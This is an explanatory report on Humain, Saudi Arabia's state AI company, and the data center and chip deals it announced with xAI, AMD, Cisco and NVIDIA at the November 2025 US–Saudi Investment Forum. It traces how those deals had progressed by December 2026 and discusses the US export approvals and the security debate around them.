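# The US–Saudi Investment Forum of November 2025 and the Humain AI Deals

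## What was the forum, and what is Humain?

The US–Saudi Investment Forum was a business conference at the Kennedy Center in Washington on 19 November 2025. It took place during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. The crown prince, who is Saudi Arabia's de facto ruler, had met President Donald Trump at the White House the day before the forum, and both men addressed it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, spoke before them, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

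The main AI deals all involved Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had launched six months earlier. xAI agreed to develop a data center of 500 megawatts or more with Humain. The chip designer AMD and the networking company Cisco planned a joint venture with it for up to 1 gigawatt, and NVIDIA and Humain announced a plan to deploy up to 600,000 NVIDIA chips. Jones (2025), in *MBS' visit heralds in tech deals*, also listed a project with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 1 gigawatt. The title of Boak (2025), *'Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing'*, quotes what Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told the forum about the scale of the plans.

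The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Much of that power goes to GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. According to EnterpriseAM, a business news service, Humain's first planned site would draw 50 MW for 18,000 NVIDIA chips. That is about 2.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment, or roughly what an electric kettle draws. At that rate, 500 MW would run about 180,000 chips, though this is only a rough guide because the power needed per chip changes with each generation of hardware.

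The announcements also committed the companies to less than purchase orders would have. Humain (2025) and xAI, in *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), both called their deal a "framework agreement", a signed statement of what the parties intend to do together, which leaves the binding contracts for later. AMD, Cisco and Humain announced "plans to establish" their joint venture, a company the three would own together. Figures given as "up to" an amount set a maximum but no minimum.

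### The company

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the week of Trump's visit to Riyadh. FTI Consulting, which distributed the press release in the United States, used the timing to promote it, sending it to one contact with the words "as you prepare for President Trump's visit". The release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), named the crown prince, who also chairs PIF, as chairman of the new company. PIF wanted one operating company to bring together the kingdom's data center initiatives, buy hardware and invest across the AI industry.

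Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, became chief executive the same month. He had been an executive at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Before that, he had launched Rakuten Symphony, a telecoms software business, and held a senior post at the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio.

Humain says it has four lines of business: data centers, computing infrastructure and cloud services, AI models, and finished applications. Its best-known model is ALLaM, an Arabic large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which runs its Humain Chat app. Humain also sells laptops and Humain One, an AI operating system for businesses. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, judged that the company might matter most as a builder of data centers that it leases to cloud providers and AI developers. The November deals fit that judgement, because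 they concern buildings, power and chips far more than Humain's own models and software.

PIF no longer owns the company alone; it holds 51% and Aramco holds 49%. PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet on 28 October 2025, three weeks before the forum, for Aramco to take a minority stake (The National, *Aramco to take minority stake in Saudi AI startup Humain*, 2025). They announced the deal's completion on 1 November 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). For its share, Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The Saudi state therefore keeps control, although Amin hopes to list the company in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

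Humain's targets for data center capacity have changed somewhat. In May 2025 Amin told the *Financial Times* that he aimed to build 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion. By August the 2034 target had become 6 GW, according to Semafor. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that in September 2026 the company was still working towards 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, and said it was on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran. According to official Saudi figures that Hancock cites, all the data centers in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain's 2030 target is about four times the 2026 total.

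In the November 2026 release on Aramco's purchase, the figure for 2030 rose to 3 GW. It appears in the standard company description near the end, while the announcement itself mentions capacity by 2030 without a number. The release doesn't explain the increase. Aramco's computing assets might account for part of it, but that is a guess, and 1.9 GW remains the target to compare with the November 2025 deals.

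### What Humain had already signed in May

Humain's first large agreements date from 13 May 2025, the day after its launch, while Trump was in Riyadh. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build data centers with up to 500 MW of capacity over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand of NVIDIA's most advanced chips. The first phase was to be 18,000 GB300s. The GB300 was still the most advanced AI system NVIDIA sold when the forum met.

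The AMD agreement was similar in size. AMD (2025) and Humain agreed to invest up to $10 billion and deploy 500 MW over five years, at sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States. AMD was to supply processors and software, and Humain the buildings, power systems and fiber-optic links. On the same day, Cisco (2025) announced a separate initiative to help build Humain's infrastructure. Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* already described the May agreement as a joint venture, with Cisco as a participant and a first 50 MW due by the end of 2025.

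The smartphone-chip company Qualcomm had also announced a collaboration with Humain in May, and in October the two set a target of deploying 200 MW of Qualcomm's new AI systems, starting in 2026 (Qualcomm, 2025).

Much of what the companies announced in November therefore had a predecessor.

| Partner | May 2025 | November 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Up to 500 MW and several hundred thousand chips in Saudi Arabia, over five years | Up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the US, over three years | Shorter timetable; American sites |
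| AMD and Cisco | 500 MW over five years, for up to $10 billion (AMD) | Up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW | Twice the capacity; plans for a jointly owned company |
| xAI | – | A site of 500 MW or more | New partner, though its first chips come from the May plan with NVIDIA |

Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* presented the NVIDIA announcement as a revision of the May plan, and AMD (2025) described the joint venture in its November release as deepening the collaboration from May. The new figures therefore seem to replace the old ones, and adding the two together would count some capacity twice.

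The xAI deal is newer, but it also overlaps with the others. Humain said xAI would be its partner in launching the "first cluster announced earlier this year", which has roughly 18,000 GB300 chips. So the first stage of Musk's data center was the first stage of the NVIDIA plan from May, now with a well-known AI developer as a partner.

### Why both sides wanted the deals

Saudi Arabia wants income that does not depend on selling oil, and data centers are one way to get it. They use electricity to provide computing services that their owners can sell abroad over fiber-optic cable. PIF described its AI strategy as part of its mission to diversify the economy and pointed to the kingdom's position between three continents. Kahn also cites quick permits and construction, and abundant solar power alongside the oil and gas. Humain aims to serve customers in Saudi Arabia, the rest of the Middle East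 and Asia.

The commercial pitch is low cost. Amin claimed that more than 15 GW of power was available in the kingdom and that it cut the total cost of owning a data center by 20–30%, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*. Kahn reports a similar Saudi estimate, that the kingdom could serve AI software for 30% less than in the United States. These are sellers' figures, and cheap electricity alone seems unlikely to produce them. A 500 MW site running at full power all year uses about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, so cutting the price by one cent per kilowatt-hour saves about $44 million a year. That is small beside the $10 billion that AMD and Humain set as the upper limit for a 500 MW build-out. If the advantage is as large as Amin claims, much of it must come from elsewhere, perhaps cheaper construction or getting power to a site sooner.

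The chip companies wanted to sell to customers beyond the few American firms that buy most AI hardware. Huang mentioned Humain three times on NVIDIA's earnings call on the evening of the forum, in a list of customers that included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. He also took some credit for the xAI deal, telling investors that NVIDIA's partnership with Musk had allowed it to "bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia". NVIDIA stood to supply the chips whether xAI or Humain paid for them. Its competitors had more to prove. AMD, NVIDIA's chief rival, would be an exclusive technology partner of the joint venture, along with Cisco. Qualcomm was trying to enter the market for data center chips, and Humain was the first customer for its new line. Bloomberg reported in *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025) that Qualcomm's shares reached a 15-month high on the day it unveiled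 the products.

The US government's case was partly economic and partly strategic. Boak observed that Trump was counting on AI investment to deliver growth, and that foreign capital was a large part of the plan. In its November *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House presented the AI agreement with Riyadh as a way to give the kingdom American systems, protect American technology from foreign influence and let American companies shape AI worldwide. The alternative, which it left unstated, is presumably China. A country that builds its data centers around American chips needs Washington's continued goodwill to expand them. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain wants to stay inside the American AI ecosystem.

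The same facts worried some national security experts. Saudi Arabia has defense technology transfer agreements with China, Kahn notes, and Aramco, which has since become Humain's second owner, had openly discussed using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Biden administration officials had held up NVIDIA exports to G42, a comparable company in the United Arab Emirates, because they worried that the technology would reach Chinese firms. The Trump administration took the opposite risk more seriously, or at least decided that it could manage this one by attaching conditions to the sales.

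### What the two governments signed

The US and Saudi governments also reached agreements alongside the companies' deals. The White House listed in its fact sheet an AI memorandum of understanding, a joint declaration that the two sides had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, a framework on critical minerals and a Strategic Defense Agreement. Trump also approved an arms sales package that included future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, and the Saudis agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks.

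The White House and the State Department used different names for what is probably the same AI agreement. The White House called it a memorandum and, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025), announced it late on Tuesday, 18 November. The next day, the State Department published a statement on a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership". Zawya reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, had signed the partnership document on Tuesday, on the sidelines of the White House meeting.

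According to the State Department's list, quoted by MLex in *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), the partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, AI infrastructure, national capabilities and "high-value investments". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025) summarized its purpose as using Saudi land, energy and geography to build clusters of AI technology for local, regional and global demand, which is nearly the same as Humain's business plan. Even with the memorandum signed, NVIDIA and AMD still needed export authorization, the Commerce Department's permission to sell controlled chips to a named foreign buyer, which the department handled separately.

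On 18 November the crown prince also raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The kingdom had made the original commitment during Trump's visit in May, and the White House had announced it in an earlier *Fact Sheet* (2025). According to Jones, the crown prince said that $50 billion of the new total could come from building AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia alone.

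## What were xAI, AMD and Cisco to build with Humain, and what has been built?

By the end of August 2026, Humain was running AMD chips for customers, though they were older models than the companies had planned to use, and probably far fewer of them. The xAI data center still seems to exist only as an agreement.

### The xAI agreement

Under a framework agreement of 19 November 2025, which also covered software, xAI and Humain would jointly develop a network of data centers in Saudi Arabia, including a "flagship" site of 500 MW or more. Humain called this xAI's first large-scale computing project outside the United States and said it would add to xAI's existing clusters. The best known of those, Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 GPUs at the time, slightly more than the roughly 180,000 that a 500 MW site might run.

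xAI would also deploy Grok, its family of AI models, across the kingdom. Humain was to build Grok into Humain One, and xAI promised a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private body. The announcements gave no price, number of users or date for this. It should still be the easier half to deliver, since xAI can run Grok from data centers it already has.

xAI and Humain planned a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia. On stage, Musk mistakenly said 500 gigawatts, which is about the average power use of the whole United States. The first phase he described was 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). This is consistent with the first cluster of about 18,000 NVIDIA chips, which xAI would use to train future versions of Grok, as Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reported. The companies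 gave no dates for the other 450 MW.

### Who would own the site and pay for it?

Neither company said in its announcement who would own the site, who would buy the chips or what the project would cost. xAI wrote that the partners would "design, build, and operate" the data centers, and Bloomberg reported that Musk planned for xAI to develop the site with Humain. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI gains first access to Saudi supercluster* instead described Humain as the builder and xAI as its first customer. That account needs some caution because it also assigned all 600,000 chips from the separate NVIDIA plan to this site.

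Both descriptions could be true. In its release, Humain said it would contribute low-cost design, construction and operation, and credited xAI with expertise in AI systems and in running large clusters efficiently. Under that division of work, Humain would lease data centers to xAI, which would help design them. Before the forum, xAI had also held talks about leasing data center space in Saudi Arabia. A lease is therefore the most likely arrangement, but the companies have not confirmed it.

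Who carries the risk depends on whether Humain is xAI's landlord or its co-owner. AMD's May agreement, also for 500 MW, is a rough guide to the sums involved, with a ceiling of $10 billion. As landlord, Humain would have to find most of the money before xAI paid any rent, and would then depend heavily on one tenant. As co-owner, xAI would have to raise its own share while losing money quickly. It lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *What we know so far about the SpaceX IPO*.

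### Humain's stake in xAI and SpaceX

The first large payment known between the two companies went from Humain to xAI. Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported in February that Humain had invested $3 billion and become "a significant minority shareholder". The money was part of a $20 billion funding round that closed shortly before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, dates the merger to 2 February 2026.

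Humain's xAI shares then became SpaceX shares. Bloomberg estimated the holding at 0.24% of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion, according to EnterpriseAM. That would make the stake worth $3 billion, roughly what Humain had paid. At the $1.75 trillion discussed for SpaceX's listing in June, the same percentage would be worth about $4.2 billion.

The stake gives Humain very little power to get a data center built, though it may prove a good investment. EnterpriseAM reported that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes in the listed company. Humain's economic share is a quarter of one percent. Its influence on the project has to come from what it can offer, such as cheap electricity, a finished building or financing.

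In its February release, Humain linked the investment to the November agreement, under which it said the two companies had "committed to jointly develop more than 500MW" of data center and computing infrastructure. "Committed" is stronger than "framework agreement". The November plan was for one flagship site of 500 MW or more, but the February wording would also allow several smaller sites that add up to that amount. The looser wording may only be a press officer's shorthand, and Semafor still wrote of a single 500 MW data center.

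### What has become of the 500 MW site?

No report of construction on the xAI site seems to have appeared by December 2026. Oladimeji (2025), in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*, noted three days after the forum that the companies had not revealed a location, and they do not appear to have named one since. They also do not seem to have made public a binding contract or a builder. Work could be going on unannounced, but a project of this size would be hard to hide for long, and both companies usually advertise their progress.

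Humain has meanwhile started building elsewhere. With the developer DataVolt, it has begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the industrial city of Saudi Arabia's giant Neom development on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom is the cloud company Nebius. Humain did not need xAI to start the campus, which would have room for xAI later.

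On the same day, Humain expanded its NVIDIA deal, and the expansion included 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer may be xAI, since 50 MW is also the size of Musk's first phase, but this is weak evidence because several other American companies could want that much.

SpaceX has been expanding much faster at home. Its computing capacity grew from 0.4 GW in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 GW a year later, SiliconANGLE reported. The 1 GW it added is twice the planned capacity of the Saudi flagship.

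It has also begun to rent some of that capacity to competitors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). EnterpriseAM reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month to use about 110,000 NVIDIA chips from October 2026 to June 2029.

These contracts suggest that SpaceX does not urgently need Saudi data centers to train Grok, though it may still be interested in them. Google's payments work out to about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, the first 18,000 chips in Saudi Arabia would bring in about $150 million a month. SpaceX could rent Saudi capacity from Humain and resell it at a profit if Humain's costs are as low as it says. But Humain can also sell directly to the same customers, so it has less reason to wait for SpaceX.

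### The joint venture with AMD and Cisco

AMD and Cisco would hold minority stakes in a joint venture led by Humain and share its profits and losses, which exposed them to more business risk than an ordinary supplier accepts. Their chief executives and Amin described these terms in an interview the day before the forum, reported in Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). The executives did not disclose the size of the stakes or how much each company would invest.

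AMD and Cisco were also the joint venture's exclusive technology partners, so it would buy its AI chips from AMD and its networking equipment from Cisco, both of them shareholders. Those sales would bring the two companies revenue early on, whether or not the data centers later made money, and could offset part of any loss on their shares. The exclusivity applied only to the joint venture, so Humain could still use NVIDIA or Qualcomm chips in its other data centers.

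Cisco's sales staff would also help find customers for data centers that the partners had yet to build. Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, cited the company's 25 years of experience designing sales incentives. Amin described a market of roughly 4.5 billion people across Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

The 100 MW first phase, in Saudi Arabia, was to use AMD's MI450 chips. The target was up to 1 GW by 2030, and AMD (2025) also described a "shared ambition" to reach several gigawatts. AMD expected the joint venture to "begin operations in 2026", which could happen before its first data center was full or even finished. Amin told Reuters that the partners planned to build the first stage in 2026 and run it entirely on renewable energy.

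The timetable was tight. In November 2025, construction had not begun, according to Amin, and AMD had not yet released the MI450. Within about 13 months, Humain needed a building with 100 MW of power and AMD needed to deliver a new generation of chips.

### Luma AI, the first customer

Amin said that Luma AI, an American startup whose models generate video, had contracted to buy the entire 100 MW from the venture. A signed customer makes a data center much easier to finance, and on paper this contract was the firmest commitment in either this project or xAI's.

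Humain, however, led a $900 million funding round for Luma, according to a headline from Middle East AI News, so some of the money Luma would spend on Humain's computers could have come from Humain. Such arrangements are common in the AI industry and aren't necessarily unsound, since a startup with good models may earn enough to cover its own costs. But Luma's order is weaker evidence of outside demand than the same order from a company Humain had not funded.

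### What was running by August 2026

On 31 August 2026, at the Saudi technology conference LEAP, the three companies announced that their first AMD systems were live. AMD (2026) said these used MI355X chips, the generation before the MI450, with Cisco's networking equipment. Humain was renting the systems to customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad for training models and for inference (running trained models to answer users' requests).

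The companies did not state the system's size in megawatts. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the largest AMD inference cluster outside the United States, and Amin said that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, Middle East AI News reported. Each MI355X can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 13,000 of them would need about 18 MW, plus power for cooling, networking and other equipment. At the 2.8 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's first NVIDIA site, the total would be about 36 MW. Even that is little more than a third of the 100 MW first phase, and it counts all the chips due by the end of 2026, so the part running in August may have been smaller.

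The companies plan a larger next phase of up to 250 MW of MI400-series chips, the family that includes the MI450. They intend to start deploying the chips in 2027 and bring the first capacity online in the second half of that year.

| | Plan of November 2025 | Statement of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in 2026 | Joint venture to begin operations; 100 MW first phase under construction | MI355X system live, size not given |
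| MI400-series chips | 100 MW of MI450s in the first phase | Up to 250 MW from 2027, online from the second half |
| First customer | Luma AI, for all 100 MW | Customers not named |
| Target for 2030 | Up to 1 GW | Up to 1 GW |

The August statement does not mention the 100 MW phase or Luma AI. The most likely explanation is that the original first phase slipped by about a year and became part of the 250 MW, and that Humain installed a smaller number of available chips in the meantime. Middle East AI News described the live system as the first phase, but it uses different chips from those announced for that phase in November and apparently has less capacity. It may not belong to the joint venture either. AMD wrote that Humain was delivering the MI355X service, and mentioned the joint venture only in connection with the later capacity.

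The companies gave no reason for the change. The MI450 may not have been widely available yet, which could partly explain it. Middle East AI News still described the MI355X as AMD's flagship at the end of August. It is unclear whether Luma has kept its contract, reduced it or moved to other Humain capacity.

AMD says the joint venture "remains on track" for up to 1 GW by 2030. If the full 250 MW were running by the end of 2027, the partners would have to add another 250 MW in each of the next three years. A company that can build several sites at once could keep up that pace, but the partners have not yet shown they can complete one phase of that size.

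### Is Together AI's 250 MW the same capacity?

Humain announced another 250 MW project at LEAP on the same day, with Together AI, an American cloud company that runs open-source AI models for developers. Together AI does not say that it replaced Luma as the joint venture's customer. Its statement describes "a new 250 megawatt data center" in Saudi Arabia and Humain's "multi-chip" infrastructure, without naming AMD, Cisco or the joint venture. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure* reported the two agreements as separate deals.

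The schedule supports the same conclusion, at least for the first chips. According to Techstrong IT, Together AI was to receive 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the full 120,000 in 2027. The first batch would arrive months before the joint venture starts to deploy its MI400s. Together AI did not identify the chips' maker, so some of the later ones could still come from the joint venture.

Techstrong IT reported a third 250 MW figure, the combined capacity that Humain expected its sites in Riyadh and Dammam to reach by early 2027. That is too early to include the joint venture's next phase, but some of Together AI's chips could go to those sites. The two agreements are best treated as separate, but they may not add up to 500 MW of new capacity, because Humain has not said which customers will use which buildings.

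The Together AI deal also divides the risk differently from Luma's. Luma had contracted to buy a fixed amount of capacity, whereas Together AI will use Humain's chips and give Humain a share of the revenue, so Humain's income will depend on how much computing Together AI sells. Together AI expects more than $5 billion in annualized revenue in the first year. That is about $42,000 per chip per year, less than half the rate Google has agreed to pay SpaceX. The chips and terms may differ, but the comparison makes the forecast look reasonable if the chips arrive on time and stay in use.

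By the same forecast, 250 MW can earn $5 billion a year, so the 100 MW Luma ordered could earn about $2 billion. Luma would presumably pay Humain a lower, wholesale price, but its entire $900 million funding round might not have covered the first year's payments.

### The two projects in December 2026

| Project | Promised size and date | Type of commitment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
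| xAI and Humain | 500 MW or more, starting with 50 MW; no dates | Framework agreement; owner, cost and location not announced | No public sign of construction; Humain holds about 0.24% of SpaceX, xAI's owner |
| AMD, Cisco and Humain | 100 MW first phase, planned for 2026; up to 1 GW by 2030 | Planned joint venture, with Luma AI contracted to buy the first 100 MW | Smaller MI355X system live since August; up to 250 MW of newer chips planned from 2027 |

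## How many NVIDIA chips was Humain to receive, and how many was it allowed to import?

Humain planned to deploy up to 600,000 NVIDIA chips within three years. On the day it announced the plan, the US government allowed it to import the equivalent of 35,000.

### The plan for 600,000 chips

The larger figure covers Saudi Arabia and the United States together. Humain did not say how many chips each country would get, what they would cost or how many would arrive each year. An even pace would mean 200,000 a year.

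The American part was Humain's first expansion into the United States. Humain planned to develop a campus there with Global AI, an American builder of AI data centers. The campus would use GB300s and serve businesses, public bodies and developers of the most advanced AI models. Humain did not announce its location or how many chips it would use.

AWS would run up to 150,000 chips in a Riyadh data center called an "AI Zone". Humain described them all as NVIDIA GPUs, but Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) calls them "AI accelerators" and counts Amazon's own Trainium chips among them, along with NVIDIA GB300s. Amazon's description is probably more accurate, since AWS would deploy and manage the equipment. NVIDIA's share of the 150,000 is therefore unknown.

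The first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s, which Humain would launch with xAI, is almost certainly part of the 600,000, since it was carried over from the May plan. The Global AI campus and the rest of the xAI site are probably included too. It is less clear whether the AWS chips are. Humain listed them as part of its wider work with NVIDIA, but AWS might buy them itself, and some would not be NVIDIA chips. It is safest to treat 600,000 as the ceiling for the whole plan and not add the partners' figures to it.

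### Why Humain needed permission

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips mainly to keep China from getting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licenses. Exports to Saudi Arabia already required a license before 2025, partly because chips sold to a third country can end up in China.

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the license requirement to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025) reported that Microsoft and NVIDIA complained that the rule stifled innovation. In May the Trump administration announced that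 it would not enforce the new requirements.

Exporters still need a license, as they have since November 2023, to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them in another country. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In practice, chip sales to the Gulf still needed licenses after the change of policy. In October 2025 BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips for projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but the buyers were American companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Humain and its Emirati counterpart, G42, had to wait another month for approval.

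### What the Commerce Department authorized

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department also promised to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to both countries, but gave no number or date for further approvals.

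The word "equivalent" means that the limit is on computing power, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explained. Humain could import more than 35,000 chips if they were less powerful than the GB300, and fewer if they were more powerful. The wording also suggests that AMD chips would count towards the limit, although the department did not publish a conversion table.

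Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* quotes Amin's announcement that Humain had received "the full export control approvals" for NVIDIA's latest chips. "Full" may have been accurate for the chips Humain was about to order, but the 35,000 approved chips were only about 6% of the 600,000 in the plan it announced the same day.

That percentage somewhat overstates the gap, because chips installed in the United States need no export permission. If half of the 600,000 chips went to American sites, the authorization would cover about 12% of the rest. The 35,000 authorized chips would be enough for Saudi Arabia only if Humain installed the other 565,000 in the United States, and nobody has suggested that it would.

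Humain's American partners might also import chips under their own licenses, as Oracle did in the UAE. AWS could do this for its Riyadh site. The limit of 35,000 covers only Humain's own purchases, so the total for Saudi Arabia could be higher.

The first NVIDIA chips reached Humain within six weeks. Amin announced their arrival on 29 December 2025 and said his team would have them running before the new year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). He did not say how many had arrived.

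### How much power the chips would need

The companies announced some deals in chips and others in megawatts, so comparing them requires a conversion. The most recent figures for this are from October 2026, when Humain announced a further 84 MW of NVIDIA capacity and estimated it at about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the power for other equipment.

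At this rate, the 35,000 authorized chips would need about 110 MW, just over a fifth of the capacity of the 500 MW flagship data center that xAI and Humain announced the same day. That data center would hold about 160,000 chips. The first cluster's 18,000 chips would need about 56 MW, close to the 50 MW that Musk gave for xAI's first phase.

These figures are rough because companies do not always count cooling the same way and the October expansion combines two generations of chip. Its 6,000 B300s, from the same Blackwell family as the GB300, need about 2.3 kilowatts each, while its 21,000 chips from NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin generation need about 3.3. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman assumed 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each.

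| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per chip | Power for 18,000 chips | Power for 35,000 chips | Chips in 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soliman's 500,000 chips per GW | 2.0 | 36 MW | 70 MW | 250,000 |
| October 2026, B300s only | 2.3 | 42 MW | 82 MW | 214,000 |
| Humain's first planned site | 2.8 | 50 MW | 97 MW | 180,000 |
| October 2026, all 84 MW | 3.1 | 56 MW | 109 MW | 161,000 |
| October 2026, Vera Rubin only | 3.3 | 60 MW | 117 MW | 150,000 |

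Even on Soliman's assumption that a gigawatt needs 500,000 chips, the chips authorized for Humain and G42 together would fill only 14% of one gigawatt of the sites Humain was promising. Humain's share alone would fill 7%. Soliman called the first sale "modest" and argued that it mattered because it set up a legal route for much larger ones.

At 3.1 kilowatts each, the 600,000 chips would draw almost the 1.9 GW that Humain was targeting for all its Saudi data centers in 2030. The NVIDIA plan was supposed to be complete by late 2028. Unless a large share of the chips went to the United States, Humain would have to reach its 2030 target two years early with NVIDIA's chips alone, leaving no room for the gigawatt it planned with AMD and Cisco. At the same rate, 150,000 chips at the AWS site would need about 465 MW, while the project's 100 MW first stage would hold about 32,000.

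### The argument over security

Critics in Washington, including some in the Trump administration, feared that chips sold to the Gulf would help China. Martin Chorzempa, a China specialist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told DW in May 2025 that China might divert the chips or access them remotely. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced a bill that month to keep advanced American chips from reaching China.

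Diversion is probably the easier of Chorzempa's two risks to police. NVIDIA sells GB300s in racks of 72 that weigh more than a ton, so 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, which inspectors could count. Remote use is harder to detect because a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet, including through a subsidiary or reseller, without any chip leaving Riyadh.

Chorzempa also suggested that Chinese AI researchers who cannot work in the United States might move to the Gulf to get access to chips. Inspecting server racks would not prevent that, and much of it might be legal.

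Another concern was that the United States would move computing power abroad and create a competitor. Chorzempa thought that Gulf companies with plenty of money and energy might develop models to compete with American ones. As long as advanced chips are scarce, each one sent to Riyadh also leaves one fewer for American data centers. At the authorized scale this matters little, since xAI's Colossus alone had almost six times as many GPUs as Humain could import. It would matter more if most of the 600,000 went to Saudi Arabia.

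David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued for exports on the grounds that countries such as Saudi Arabia would take part in the AI revolution anyway, and "if we reject them, we will drive them into China's arms". Soliman added that the United States needs more computing power than China to keep its lead, and that partners in the Gulf can help supply it. He also expected American AI companies to use the region as a base for serving Asia and Africa.

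Sacks's argument depends partly on whether China could have supplied enough good chips to be a real alternative. If it couldn't, Saudi Arabia would have had to wait for American chips, and the US government could have asked for stricter terms. But his argument also covers software and long-term habits. A country that builds its first large data centers around NVIDIA's systems will find it costly to switch later.

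The US government has since weakened the case against Humain by approving chip sales to China. It approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is about 25 times Humain's allowance. The chips were probably less powerful than GB300s, so Chinese companies may still want access to the newest generation through the Gulf, but they have less reason to seek ordinary computing power there.

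### What is known about Humain's safeguards

Very little about the safeguards is public. The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements. It said that BIS would monitor compliance and "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements," which suggests that some details were still unsettled when it announced the approvals.

G42 has a named system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says meets Commerce Department guidelines. Middle East AI News described that system in its report on the approvals but mentioned none for Humain, and Humain does not appear to have published one since. Humain may still have safeguards, as companies often keep security arrangements confidential, but outsiders cannot check whether any safeguards cover remote customers as well as the chips.

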